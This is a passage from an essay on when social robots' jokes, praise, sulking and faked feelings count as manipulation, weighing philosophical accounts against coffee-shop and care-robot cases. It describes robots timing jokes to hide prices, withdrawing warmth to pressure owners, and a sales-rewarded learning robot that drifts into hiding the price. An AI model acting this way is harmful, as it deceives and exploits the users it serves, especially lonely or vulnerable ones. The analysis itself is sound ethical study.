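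Disrespect is the most promising of the three because it can explain why harmless manipulation is still objectionable. But if respect meant offering only cold, logical arguments, this explanation would also rule out acceptable appeals to emotion. Noggle avoids this problem by including emotions among the things a manipulator can damage, so on his account respecting someone can involve appealing to their feelings.

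Other explanations depend on the relationship between the people involved. Greenspan suggests that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a relationship, which differ from one relationship to another. Flattery that is harmless from a market trader could be a serious wrong from a doctor, because patients rely on doctors for honest advice. Noggle similarly thinks that close friends have an unspoken agreement not to manipulate each other. Sophie Gibert (2023) denies that manipulation is wrong in itself and thinks it is wrong only when it infringes some other right. Her view would make the definition of manipulation much less important, but she would have to find such a right in every clear case of wrongful manipulation.

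### Is it always wrong?

Few philosophers think that giving people false beliefs or stirring their emotions is always manipulation. A poker player who bluffs is trying to mislead the other players, and a film director may work hard to make an audience cry over people who don't exist. The players and the audience have agreed to this, so they have no grounds for complaint.

Some manipulation may be justified but still regrettable. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the hypothetical case of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Most people would approve because lives are at stake, but many would also say the interrogator should have used an honest method if one had been available, whereas nobody thinks poker players should look for an honest alternative to bluffing.

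Baron holds that we should presume manipulation is wrong, but that in some settings the presumption doesn't apply, and in others something more important outweighs the wrong. Gorin also denies that manipulation always counts against an act. It is more controversial whether manipulation can be justified because it benefits the person manipulated.

Cohen rejects even the presumption against manipulation. He argues that it isn't typically bad and only seems so because people think of the worst examples. In his view, much of it makes social life easier, such as calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation can go well. This is partly a disagreement about words, since Cohen counts many things as manipulation that Noggle would not. On a definition as broad as Cohen's or Klenk's, showing that something is manipulation is not enough to show that it is wrong.

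### The tests compared

| Account | The test | Did Janice's father manipulate her? |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Did the influence go around the person's reasoning or disrupt it? | Only if guilt distorted her judgement |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | Was the influencer trying to cause a belief, desire or emotion that they themselves thought was faulty? | No, he thought her guilt was fitting |
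| Pressure | Did the influencer make refusal unpleasant, while leaving an acceptable alternative? | Yes |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Was the person unaware of the influence, and unable to notice it easily? | No |
| Indifference to reasons (Gorin, Klenk) | Did the influencer disregard whether the method revealed reasons to the person? | Yes, according to Klenk |
| Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Did the influence fail to engage the person's capacity for reflection sufficiently? | Depends on how much reflection he owed her |

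## When is a robot's joke manipulative?

Suppose a buyer values coffee A at 6 and coffee B at 7. The robot selling coffee A knows a joke that the buyer would value at 2. If the robot tells the joke only to people who take A, the buyer is choosing between 8 and 7, so taking A is reasonable even though B is the better coffee. If the robot tells the joke first, the buyer gets those 2 points with either coffee. A is then worth 8 and B is worth 9, so B is still ahead by 1.

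If the buyer switches to A after that joke, something else must explain the switch. Perhaps they like the robot, feel grateful to it, or were laughing when they would otherwise have been comparing prices. A buyer who likes the robot or feels grateful to it might enjoy pleasing it, and getting 1.5 points of satisfaction from taking its coffee would make A the reasonable choice again. People buy from a friendly stallholder for the same reason. Distraction makes the buyer worse at comparing the coffees without giving them anything more to gain from A.

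An open offer of a joke worth 2 points can also reasonably win over only buyers who prefer B by less than 2 points. A distracted buyer's loss has no such limit, because they may miss a large difference in price as easily as a small one. The open offer can still go wrong if the robot oversells its joke, since nobody can judge a joke before hearing it. If the joke is worth only half a point, the buyer has given up 7 points for 6.5.

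The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Joseph Raz's view that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves people's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". This suggests worrying about a joke told before the choice, because it can't work by improving one of the options. But comparing the options' values isn't enough to tell which jokes are manipulative. Suppose a companion robot is normally pleasant company, worth 2 points, but turns cold whenever its owner picks B. The owner is now choosing between 8 and 7, like the buyer with the open offer. However, a buyer who turns down the joke still has a coffee worth 7, as if the robot had never spoken, while an owner who picks B drops from 9 to 7.

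### Six cases

The accounts of manipulation are easier to compare on specific cases:

- **Opening joke.** A shop robot jokes about Monday mornings, then accurately describes the coffee's taste, strength and price.
- **Open offer.** The robot promises a joke to anyone who takes coffee A.
- **Covering the price.** Coffee A costs more than B, and the robot times its punchline for the moment when the price appears on its screen.
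- **Withdrawn warmth.** A companion robot chats happily until its owner refuses to order its maker's coffee, then hardly speaks all evening.
- **Constant praise.** A kitchen robot says "good choice" whatever its owner eats.
- **Memorable warning.** A care robot reminds a resident not to have grapefruit with her tablets by joking that the two have divorced and can't sit at the same table.

"Yes" means that the case is manipulative according to the given account. When an account depends on the influencer's intentions, the verdict is based on the intentions of the robot's designers.

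| Case | Bypassing or disrupting reason | Trickery | Pressure | Hidden influence | Indifference to reasons | Too little reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening joke | No | No | No | No | Depends | No |
| Open offer | No | No | No | No | Probably not | No |
| Covering the price | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Withdrawn warmth | Depends | Depends | Yes | No | Yes | Probably |
| Constant praise | No | Depends | No | Depends | Probably | Depends |
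| Memorable warning | No | No | No | No | Depends | No |

### Jokes that come with information

The opening joke passes nearly every test because the buyer still hears the facts and has time to weigh them. The joke may make the buyer like the robot, but most people know that sellers joke to be liked, so the influence is not hidden in Susser and colleagues' sense. The pitch could still mislead people, with or without the joke, if the robot mentioned only flattering facts.

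On Klenk's account, whether a robot's joke is manipulative depends on why its designers included it. If they added it so that people would listen to the facts, it isn't manipulative. If they added it because it raised sales, and would have been willing to replace the facts with a jingle, it is. Klenk earlier called manipulators "careless", but in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) he calls them indifferent, because many of them plan very carefully. For example, a company that tests a thousand jokes and keeps the one that sells the most coffee is careful about sales but indifferent to whether customers learn anything.

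Klenk also looks at what a design is for, so on his account a design can be manipulative even if no employee meant to manipulate anyone. He suggests comparing the method the designers chose with the one they would have chosen if they had wanted to show people the relevant reasons. An opening joke does well on this comparison if it gets more customers to listen to the price, and badly if the designers left out the price to make room for it.

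In the coffee experiment by Hashemian and colleagues, one robot told jokes and only its rival gave facts, so the joking robot looks manipulative on Klenk's account. On Noggle's account, it is manipulative only if its designers meant to lead people astray.

The memorable warning is an example of what Noggle calls "non-rational counselling". The divorce joke helps the resident pay attention to something that matters, though it is not an argument. For Noggle, the same technique can be manipulation or counselling, depending on what the influencer intends. The designers should still check that the joke doesn't make her take the warning less seriously, as humour sometimes does.

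The joke could fare worse on Klenk's account. The robot tells the resident to avoid grapefruit but doesn't explain that it can change how much of some medicines reaches the blood. If the designers care only that she avoids grapefruit, and not whether she understands why, they are acting manipulatively on his definition. It would be strange to blame them for that, and Klenk doesn't say that all manipulation is wrong. They could also avoid the problem by having the robot add a sentence of explanation.

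### Covering the price

The joke that hides the price is manipulative by every account of manipulation except the one based on pressure. That exception is a weak defence, since manipulation doesn't have to involve pressure.

Noggle describes manipulators who flood someone's attention with irrelevant information so that the person can't concentrate on what is relevant. The distraction can be true and even welcome. In one of his examples, two people at dinner are competing for the affection of a third. One mentions a new chemistry finding to the other, a chemist, knowing that it will set off a long monologue that annoys the third person. The chemist may be grateful for the news. Similarly, a robot's joke may keep a buyer from noticing the price, even if the buyer is grateful for the joke.

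The punchline might also cover the price by accident, in which case, on Noggle's account, the designers haven't manipulated anybody. But suppose the company uses a program that tries different timings and keeps whichever sells the most coffee. The program could settle on a timing that covers the price without anyone having planned it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that we might still call such a system manipulative if its designers didn't take enough care to prevent this. That seems reasonable, particularly if the company later finds out why the timing works and keeps using it.

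### Withdrawn warmth and constant praise

The robot that goes quiet pressures its owner openly, because its silence works only if the owner notices it and connects it with the refusal. As with Hansel's sulking, Noggle's verdict depends on whether the silence is meant to work through sympathy. If the designers want the owner to feel sorry for a robot they believe has no feelings, the silence is trickery as well as pressure.

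It can be hard to tell whether a robot is withdrawing warmth or merely not offering extra. A robot that promises a joke in return for a walk is offering something extra on its first day in the house, but after a year of jokes with no conditions, it is withholding something the owner has come to expect. An owner who bought the robot for companionship has an even stronger complaint, because the robot is making them earn something they have already paid for.

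Praise that is the same for every dish can't steer the owner towards a particular one, but it may still affect what they think of their dinner or how much they like the robot. The designers are trying to cause an unfitting emotion if they think pizza is a poor choice and want the owner to feel proud of it, but not if they mean "good choice" as a pleasantry, like "have a nice day". The owner will probably notice within a week that the robot praises everything, and after that little is hidden from them. Praise could matter much more if the owner were about to sign a loan agreement, since it might discourage them from reconsidering.

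Praise is harder to defend when it depends on what the owner chooses and the owner doesn't know that. Noggle retells a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. A kitchen robot could train its owner in the same way by praising only salad. Noggle considers such conditioning manipulative if it is meant to create a desire that doesn't match what the person thinks they have reason to do, and therapy if the desire does match. So someone who bought the robot to help them eat more salad has little reason to complain, but someone whose robot is secretly training them to prefer its maker's brand does have reason to.

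### Open offers and bribes

The open offer does well on all six accounts. Even Klenk's probably allows it, because an offer works only if the buyer understands it, so the robot has to show them at least one reason for taking A. *The Ethics and Economics of Incentivizing the Uninformed* (2017) notes that economists often favour incentives because they simply add to people's choices, while ethicists tend to be uneasy about them in cases such as organ donation. The coffee offer also adds a choice, since the buyer can still have B without the joke.

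But an offer can be wrong without being manipulative. In *Ethics and Incentives* (2006), political scientist Ruth Grant treats incentives as a form of power, like coercion and persuasion. She judges them by their purpose, whether people accept them voluntarily, and their effect on the character of those involved. In CFA Institute's *Untangling the Ethics of Incentives* (2012), she gives bribery as an obvious example of a voluntary deal that is still unethical.

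A joke offered for choosing coffee A isn't normally a bribe. An article in Mises Daily, a libertarian publication, argues that a favour to someone spending their own money is generally just a discount. But suppose the buyer is choosing for an office of 20 people, including themselves. Each person values B at 7 points and A at 6, so B is worth 140 to the office and A is worth 120. The joke is worth 2 points to the buyer and nothing to anyone else. The buyer therefore gets 8 points from A and 7 from B, but choosing A leaves the office as a whole 18 points worse off. The robot has hidden nothing and the buyer has calculated correctly, but the offer rewards the buyer for neglecting their colleagues.

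A toy robot might offer a child a joke in return for a friend's secret. The child might accept, though few people would betray their office for a joke. According to the Cato Institute's review of Grant's 2011 book, *Strings Attached*, she is most suspicious of incentives to do something people strongly object to, especially on principle. Even young children know they should keep a promise, so by that standard the toy's offer is more suspect than one involving coffee, which few people have principles about.

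The reviewer is less convinced that incentives are to blame for how people respond to them. If paying students to learn leads some of them to cheat, he argues, the cheating is unethical, not the payment. By the same reasoning, the child was wrong to tell the secret and the robot only made an offer. Grant would answer that a person who offers a bribe is as guilty as the person who takes it. A company that makes such an offer to a six-year-old is surely guiltier than the child who accepts it.

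Grant also denies that a choice is enough to make an incentive acceptable. In the Russell Sage Foundation's *An Interview with Ruth Grant*, she points out that mice in a maze can choose between left and right. She adds that people tend to feel insulted by incentives that replace persuasion, and that paying for blood can make fewer people willing to give it. A single joke is probably too small and friendly to insult anyone, but an owner who gets one after every lap of the garden may feel the robot is treating them like a child.

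In CFA Institute's interview, Grant rejects the common assumption that persuasion is more ethical than bargaining. She contrasts courtship with seduction, both forms of persuasion. The Cato review gives the example of a young man who charms a rich widow out of her money. A robot that openly trades a joke for a sale may therefore treat its customers better than one that charms them and asks for nothing in return.

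### Is this just ordinary sociability?

A sceptic could say that a joke doesn't warrant this much concern. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that no single feature that would make manipulation wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. His point that manipulation can ease social life fits jokes, which people use to put strangers at ease. A shop robot that never tried to put customers at ease might be unpleasant to deal with.

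The coffee example supports the sceptic in one respect. A buyer who hears the joke first and then mistakenly takes A ends up with 8 points. Without the robot, they would have taken B and had 7. They could have had 9, but it would be odd to call them a victim when the robot left them better off.

Outsiders can also be too quick to conclude that someone has been manipulated. In a criticism discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Skwire suggests that two economists call some marketing manipulative because they find the customers' choices too irrational to explain otherwise. An old man who buys mediocre coffee because he enjoys the robot's jokes may be making that choice knowingly.

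A robot must have some manner, so its designers can't avoid influencing people, but this doesn't excuse timing a joke to hide the price. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about nudges, which some people defend by saying that influence is unavoidable. Passengers in a crowded subway car can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to push a rival for a job out of the door. This argument doesn't count against a cheerful voice that designers chose because people like listening to it.

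The sceptic is mostly right about a single cup of coffee, but less so when more is at stake or the choice is repeated. If a robot's charm leads someone to take a loan that is 100 points worse than the alternative, a joke worth 2 points hardly compensates them. Someone who takes A every day for a year gives up 365 points, and a joke they have already heard 50 times gives them little in return. Once the joke is worth less than 1 point, they would be better off without the robot.

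Marcia Baron's account of manipulativeness fits these repeated cases well. She describes it as a vice of trying too hard to influence others, or of influencing them in the wrong way or for the wrong ends. The opposite vice is failing to offer helpful advice or to stop a drunk guest from driving home. A shop robot that jokes once at the counter is far from either vice, but a companion robot that tries to influence every small decision in the house may not be. Klenk notes that digital technologies for changing behaviour are cheap to deploy and can use data to learn which kinds of influence work.

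Some users also have much more to lose. A robot's company might be worth 2 points to someone with many friends and 20 to someone who will speak to nobody else that day. If the robot withdraws its company after a refusal, the lonely person has reason to accept something nearly 20 points worse than what they wanted. Someone with dementia may be easier to trick because they may not notice that a joke has distracted them from the price.

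### What moves a joke across the line?

On most accounts, moving the opening joke by a few seconds so that it obscures the price is enough to make it manipulative. If the robot turns cold when the buyer says no, that matters little in a shop, where the buyer can walk out, but much more in the home of someone who relies on the robot for company. It also matters whether the designers target a weakness. A companion robot that saves its warmest conversation for its owner's loneliest evenings, then asks them to renew a subscription, is hard to defend on any account that counts pressure or indifference to reasons as manipulation.

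Other changes make less difference. A funnier joke isn't more manipulative unless it also distracts people from something they need to know. Openly attaching a condition to the joke can even make it easier to defend, as the coffee sums show. Disclosure helps when people don't know what is influencing them, but it doesn't remove pressure. An honest warning that the robot will go quiet if its owner refuses may make the silence more effective.

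Greenspan raises the suggestion that manipulation can be justified only if its target would endorse the process. The care home resident would probably be happy to learn that the grapefruit joke was meant to help her remember. A buyer who learned that the robot had timed its punchline to hide the price would probably want their money back. The test is less useful for someone so attached to a companion robot that they would approve of anything it did.

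## Does it matter that the persuader is a machine?

People also joke, flatter and sulk to get their way, and shoppers rarely object when a human seller opens with a joke. A robot that does the same needs no special defence unless it matters that the robot is a machine. Critics of social robots point to four differences: a robot displays feelings it may not have, it serves whoever makes or operates it, its makers can repeat one tactic with millions of people, and it can learn from experience which tactic works.

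### Feelings the robot may not have

A companion robot that laughs at its owner's stories seems amused, but it probably feels no amusement. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, quotes the sociologist Sherry Turkle's objection that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love". Turkle thinks such displays trick people into believing the relationship is mutual. Nyholm (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, reports a similar complaint from the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe, who argues that a robot can't truly return a favour and only appears to do so to win acceptance.

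One reply is that people fake feelings at work all the time. Berzuk and colleagues cite the argument that we want nurses to behave kindly however they feel. A shop assistant's smile may be no more sincere than a robot's, and few customers feel cheated when they realise this.

A robot's lack of feeling matters more for some kinds of influence than for others. A joke is just as funny if the teller isn't amused, and a robot can accurately praise someone for saving electricity without being pleased about it. But a robot that tells its owner it will be sad if they order the pizza is giving them a reason that holds only if the robot can be sad.

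Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that a robot can deceive people even if its designers never meant anyone to believe in its sadness. They judge deception by what a person comes to believe, not by what the designers intended. The viceroy butterfly, they point out, deceives birds by resembling an inedible species without intending anything. Paro's makers wanted to comfort people, not to pass the robot off as a live seal, but some users still get the impression that it has a mind. Even ordinary baby dolls can have this effect. Some people with dementia believe that their doll is a real baby, try to feed it and give up their own bed for it.

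Tom Sorell and Heather Draper call a robot deceptive only if its makers intend people to believe something false, such as that Paro is a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey criticise this view, but the disagreement is partly about the word "deceptive", since Sharkey and Sharkey don't think all deception is wrong. They object when it does harm, for instance if relatives visit an older person less because she seems to have company, or if a school lets a robot make decisions about children that it can't understand. They hold makers partly responsible for harmful false beliefs that the makers should have foreseen.

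Danaher thinks critics confuse several kinds of deception. On his definition, a robot deceives when it gives a signal that breaks the expectations people normally attach to such signals, and this serves some further purpose of the robot or a third party. He distinguishes three kinds:

- **External state deception** is about the world outside the robot, as when a shop robot falsely says that the cheaper coffee has sold out.
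- **Superficial state deception** suggests that the robot has an ability or inner state that it lacks, as when a robot without feelings says it is hurt.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals an ability or state that the robot does have, as when it turns its eyes away but keeps filming with a hidden camera.

Danaher thinks a robot's lie about the coffee is as wrong as a person's, and that hidden cameras are the most serious problem. He argues that a superficial display usually isn't deception. We can't look into anybody's mind, so behaviour is our best evidence that other people care about us, and he would apply the same standard to robots. If a robot acts as if it cares about its owner, the owner is entitled to treat that care as genuine. But the behaviour has to be consistent and reasonably complete. Painted eyes don't show that a robot can see, and an affectionate robot that works against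 its owner may be a false friend.

This argument overlooks our evidence about why robots behave as they do. A stranger who laughs at a joke most likely finds it funny, whereas a robot more likely laughs because engineers copied the sound people make when something is funny. Danaher denies that what a robot is made of should outweigh how it behaves, but the reason for its behavior is a different kind of evidence from what it is made of. Berzuk and colleagues add that superficial displays can do harm, because people who overestimate a robot may trust it too much.

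Danaher's distinctions seem to match differences in how people react. Andres Rosero and colleagues asked 498 people about robots that deceived someone in medical, cleaning and retail work. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024) reports that acceptance depended on the kind of lie.

### Are users just playing along?

Another possibility is that the displays don't fool anyone. *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (Clark and Fischer, 2023) compares social robots to hand puppets and ventriloquists' dummies. People see a machine, recognise that it depicts a character, and play along.

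In one example, a robot called Smooth brings water to three Danes and says "Cheers!" in English. One of them, Beth, lifts her glass and answers, although the robot has no arms to lift one. A moment later she talks to her friends in Danish in front of it, which would be very rude if it were a person. Beth can evidently treat the robot as a character one moment and as an object the next.

Similarly, the philosopher Tom Roberts argues that make-believe explains why people confide in a chatbot but have few qualms about wiping its memory, as Neuroscience News reports in *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*. In *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, Coeckelbergh (2018) compares such technologies to stage magic, where the magician and the audience create the illusion together.

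Sharkey and Sharkey accept the comparison with magic for audiences who know something about robots, but doubt that it fits young children or people with dementia. It also doesn't fit every healthy adult. Replika users who lost erotic role-play with their companions were so distressed that the company posted suicide prevention information. These users may well have known that their companion was a program, but they were hardly treating it as a performance.

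Even people who knowingly play along have agreed to only part of what happens. A customer buying coffee who laughs at a robot's story about its terrible weekend has agreed to pretend that the robot has weekends, but that pretence doesn't extend to the price of the coffee, which they pay with real money. Roberts warns that a likeable fictional character can persuade people to believe false things about the real world.

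People can also forget how little the machine behind the character can do. In Stanford News' *New model seeks to explain how humans interact socially with robots*, Fischer gives the example of a robot maths tutor that a parent can't leave alone with a child, because it won't notice if the child is choking.

### Four levels of deception

Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, rank machines by how human they claim to be, with each level adding to the claims of the one before. They also want the user or a guardian to give explicit consent at every level.

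| Level | What the machine claims | Example | Where it might be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No deception | Nothing human | A vacuum cleaner that moves around and beeps | Cleaning, delivery, search and rescue |
| 1: Transparent | Human looks or speech, with reminders that it is a machine | "I am just a robot" | Most uses |
| 2: Implicit | Aims of its own, which it doesn't correct | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" | Where there is a strong reason, such as learning or health |
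| 3: Explicit | Feelings, desires or a lasting self | "I love our chats" | Rare emergencies, such as preventing a suicide |

They apply the levels to an experiment in which a Nao robot tried to influence people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. The robot told some people the number its vision system had counted, and told others that it would be happy if they used its guess. The appeal to its happiness was significantly more influential, although only the count gave information about the jar. They place that appeal close to Level 3.

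They also put a joke at Level 3, in which a cleaning robot asks someone to leave the kitchen so that it can vacuum quickly and "party with you afterwards". The joke implies that the robot is the person's friend and has wishes of its own. Level 3 seems too strict, since most adults would realise that the robot doesn't really want to party.

In other cases the scale is too lenient, because it measures how human a machine pretends to be, and a robot can manipulate people without pretending to be human. A Level 1 robot could remind every customer that it is a machine and still time a joke to distract them from the price.

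### Whose side is the robot on?

When a companion robot says it would love its owner to try a new coffee, the wish belongs to whoever sells the coffee. Danaher compares this to the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Roxane falls in love with the handsome Christian because of letters that Cyrano wrote for him. Danaher suggests asking whose motives any robot's signals serve.

Human sellers serve their employers too, and customers allow for that. Danaher borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as a sale, and thick ones, such as friendship, in which people share a history and owe each other loyalty. Customers of a robot barista can't expect much more than honest dealing. But companies market companion robots as friends, so Danaher thinks these robots should meet the standards of friendship. A companion robot that secretly works against its owner betrays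 them, and its manufacturer can't excuse this by saying the robot was loyal to the company.

This conclusion holds whether or not robots are capable of friendship. A company that sells a robot as loyal should make sure it is, just as a company that sells a coat as waterproof should make sure it keeps out the rain. If a friend recommended a coffee and you later learned that the roaster was paying them, you would have a fair complaint, and so would the owner of a robot that did the same.

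Berzuk and colleagues point to another imbalance. When two people deal with each other, each can influence the other. A stallholder may lower the price for a customer who is friendly or having a bad day. A robot can appear to be moved in the same way, but it won't lower the price for that customer unless someone has programmed it to.

Designers can also exploit a user's attachment through dark patterns, which are design features that steer users against their own interests to benefit the provider. In *Identifying Dark Patterns in Social Robot Behavior*, Dula, Rosero and Phillips (2023) argue that robots could do this by using people's one-sided emotional bonds with them, and that children and older people are especially vulnerable.

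A robot's body allows dark patterns that a website can't use. Berzuk and colleagues describe a robot that can hand something to a person but can't take it back. A customer left holding a box of coffee would have to find somewhere to put it down, and some would probably find it easier to buy the coffee.

Cuteness can also be a dark pattern. Berzuk and colleagues cite Boxie, an MIT robot that got people to share seemingly unlimited personal information because it was "adorable and unthreatening". Anyone can see that a robot is cute, but people may not consider why a company made it that way.

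Cuteness can serve the user's interests. Paro's big eyes and soft fur help it comfort people, which is what its users want from it. But if a cute toy asks a child what the family buys and passes the answers to advertisers, its looks help companies get information that the parents might refuse to give them. A designer could check how much the looks matter by having a plain box ask the same questions. If people told the box much less, the designer would know that cuteness was making them less guarded, but not that it was harming them.

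### One joke and a million customers

A shop assistant who uses jokes to distract customers from prices misleads the customers of one shop, but a company that adds the same trick to its robots through a software update could mislead a million people in a day. Suppose the joke makes one customer in a hundred overpay by one euro. An assistant who serves 100 people a day would cost them one euro in total, while robots that serve a million people would cost them 10,000 euros. Few customers would complain about losing one euro, so the company could go on collecting the money for years.

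Advertisements already reach millions of people, but a poster can't time a joke to the moment a customer looks at the price. A robot combines the reach of an advertisement with some of a salesperson's ability to respond.

Scale also has advantages for customers. A company can remove a bad joke from all its robots at once, and an inspector who tests one robot learns something about every robot that runs the same program. A million shop assistants each have their own habits, and nobody could inspect them all. So the number of customers a robot's jokes reach is a good reason to check them more carefully than a person's, but it doesn't make an acceptable joke manipulative.

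### The robot that learned what people find funny

Identical robots become less alike once each learns from the people it meets. Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018), in *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot*, built such a robot at Augsburg University. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually chooses the actions with higher rewards more often.

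The robot, a Reeti with a movable face, could make a sound, grimace, tell one of three types of joke, or combine a grimace with a sound or a joke. It had 108 jokes, 19 grimaces and 23 sounds. It learned which category of action to choose and then picked an example from it at random, so that it wouldn't keep repeating its most successful joke.

A webcam watched the listener's face and a microphone picked up their voice. Several times a second, software estimated how likely it was that the person was smiling or laughing, and treated a more confident estimate as a stronger reaction. The robot averaged the scores from the punchline to the end of the action. For actions without a punchline, it started at the beginning. The reward was

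reward = ½ × average smile score + ½ × average laughter score,

which gives a number between 0 and 1. The robot tried every category once. After that, it chose the category with the highest expected reward 90% of the time and a random one the other 10%, in case it had missed something better. Its expectations also depended on how much the person was smiling and laughing just before the action, so it could learn to treat a bored listener differently from an amused one.

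Twenty-four students each watched two sessions of 25 actions. In one session the robot learned from their reactions, and in the other it chose its actions at random. Over both sessions, the learning robot did not amuse people significantly more than the random one. Weber and colleagues then compared only the first sessions, with 12 students in each group, and found that the learning robot did better. They suggest that first impressions carried over into the second session. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker because they made this comparison after the planned one had shown no significant difference.

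The robot did change its behaviour, returning to favourite categories far more often than the random version did. But it could also learn to undervalue a joke, because some students took a while to understand it and laughed only after the next action had begun.

The researchers told the students that the two sessions used different versions of the program, but not that one version was learning from their faces. More than half preferred whichever version they saw second. So people can train a robot without knowing it. In this case that was fairly harmless, because the robot was rewarded for amusing them.

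### When the reward is sales

Suppose a shop gives a similar robot a reward of 1 if the customer buys coffee A and 0 otherwise. The designers give the robot three ways to present the coffee, all with accurate facts and the price. They see the jokes as a way to make shopping more pleasant. The numbers are invented.

| What the robot does | Sales per 100 customers | Customers who cancel after reading the receipt | Sales that stand |
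|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the coffee without joking | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Jokes first, then describes the coffee | 24 | 1 | 23 |
| Describes the coffee and jokes as the price appears | 30 | 12 | 18 |

The robot tries each of three presentations on 100 customers and estimates their rewards at 0.20, 0.24 and 0.30 sales per customer. It then uses the third, a joke as the price appears, 90% of the time and picks at random among all three the other 10%. Of the next 3,000 customers, about 2,800 get the third presentation and about 100 get each of the others. The shop can expect about 884 sales (840 + 24 + 20), compared with 600 if the robot never joked.

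Nobody decided to hide the price. The robot has no concept of price, and it would have learned to tell a joke that helped people concentrate if that had earned the same reward. It can't distinguish a customer who liked the coffee from one who missed the price, because both produce a reward of 1.

If the designers instead wait until customers have read their receipts and reward only the sales that stand, the estimates become 0.20, 0.23 and 0.18, and the robot settles on joking first and then describing the coffee. It still jokes, but it no longer hides the price. The shop also makes about 682 lasting sales from 3,000 customers, instead of about 547.

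This remedy works only if customers read their receipts and can easily cancel. If most of them never notice the price, the covering joke will earn the highest reward again. Designers should therefore check which behaviour the robot has learned, as well as improving the reward.

The shop can't blame the robot for what it learned. Sharkey and Sharkey discuss an experiment in which robots evolved the ability to send each other deceptive signals that nobody had programmed. They point out that people had chosen the robots' situation and the goal they evolved to meet. Similarly, the shop chose to reward the robot for sales. Nobody meant to mislead the customers, but that is a weaker excuse on accounts of manipulation based on indifference to reasons than on Noggle's account.

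Human sellers also learn by trial and error, and some probably pick up bad habits without noticing. But a seller knows what a price is and may feel guilty when a customer comes back upset. The robot has only the information its designers give it. However, the shop can check the robot's records to see exactly when it tells jokes, and a seller's habits are harder to track.

The risk grows when a robot can adapt to each customer. Berzuk and colleagues imagine a sales robot that reads people's expressions with high-speed cameras and searches their public social media to tailor its pitch. If customers with few friends bought more after a long, warm chat, the robot could learn to give them one, even if nobody had programmed it to look for lonely people.

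### Does it help to tell people?

An obvious remedy is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, whose interests it serves and how it tries to influence them. They could then decide for themselves whether to listen. Some laws already require part of this disclosure.

Berzuk and colleagues doubt that it would be enough. They start from the medical idea of informed consent, which requires a patient to understand the information, not merely receive it. Someone who agrees to a "tissue removal" without realising that the surgeon will take out a whole organ hasn't given informed consent. With a social robot, they argue, people may not absorb even a clear explanation, because the robot's design contradicts it by repeatedly setting off their social instincts.

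They also argue that consent requires a free choice as well as understanding. A robot can weaken that freedom by combining the authority people give computers with the obligation they feel towards a companion. People can easily ignore a suggestion from a spreadsheet, but they may feel rude ignoring one from a robot that is looking at them.

Their best evidence is an experiment in which people did a series of dull tasks for a robot. The experimenters told participants they could stop at any time. When they tried to stop, the robot urged them to continue, and nearly half obeyed, even though some protested repeatedly. So telling people they can stop doesn't guarantee that they will stop when they want to.

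However, the experiment doesn't directly test disclosure, because every participant knew they could stop. More people might have obeyed if they hadn't known. Social instinct also can't fully explain the result. Some participants obeyed because they believed the robot couldn't respond to anything unexpected, so they saw no point in arguing with it. Knowing it was a machine seems to have made them more obedient.

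Berzuk and colleagues may also be too quick to infer what people will do from what they feel. Someone can cry at a film without trying to help the characters, and a customer can enjoy a robot's joke and still compare prices. Beth answered the robot's toast, but nothing suggests that she would have bought something she didn't want.

Two experiments described earlier are also relevant to disclosure, but they support different conclusions. In one, the robot that bribed people by letting them win got less help when it said bluntly that it wanted something in return, so openness may weaken a robot's influence.

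In the peppermint experiment, however, distracting jokes kept a warning about the advertiser from turning students against the brands. A notice at the shop door might therefore fail when the customer needs it, because the joke takes up the attention needed to heed it.

Neither experiment told people how a robot had learned to influence them. A direct test could use the shop robot with its three presentations. Some customers would get no notice, some would learn only that the robot is a machine, and others would learn that it times its jokes to increase sales. If customers who knew about the timing still missed the price as often as those who got no notice, Berzuk and colleagues' pessimism would have much better support.

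The roboticist Matthias Scheutz has suggested that the law require robots to keep reminding users that they are machines without emotions. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that this would stop people from becoming attached, and worry that it could spoil the comfort that some patients get from a robot pet. Babel and colleagues propose replacing the usual unread user agreement with a conversation before the robot is first used. The robot would explain who is involved, its goals, the methods it may use and what could go wrong, with examples. An owner could then allow jokes about exercise but refuse any attempt to sell things.

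Such a conversation would suit a companion robot that someone keeps for years better than a shop robot they meet for two minutes. It would also be of little use to a small child or someone with advanced dementia. Berzuk and colleagues would keep disclosure, and they also ask designers to allow a mismatch between how a robot seems and what it is only where it doesn't affect the user's decision. A shop robot could still talk about its invented weekend, for example, as long as it showed the price on its screen before the joke began and kept it there.

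## Do good ends justify a robot's emotional influence?

Suppose Margaret is 84 and lives alone. After a fall, her physiotherapist gave her leg exercises to do every morning, and her doctor prescribed a daily blood pressure tablet. She finds the exercises dull and used to skip them. Her care robot jokes with her before each session, praises her while she exercises and tells her it looks forward to their mornings together. She now exercises most days, and her legs are getting stronger.

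A robot that sells coffee could use the same techniques. If they are more acceptable in Margaret's case, it must be because they benefit her, she agreed to them, or she approves of them afterwards.

### What do health robots do?

*Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* covers 39 studies of robots that encouraged healthy habits, most often exercise. About half of the studies used praise, while only two used scolding or taunts.

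| What the robot did | Studies (of 39) | Example |
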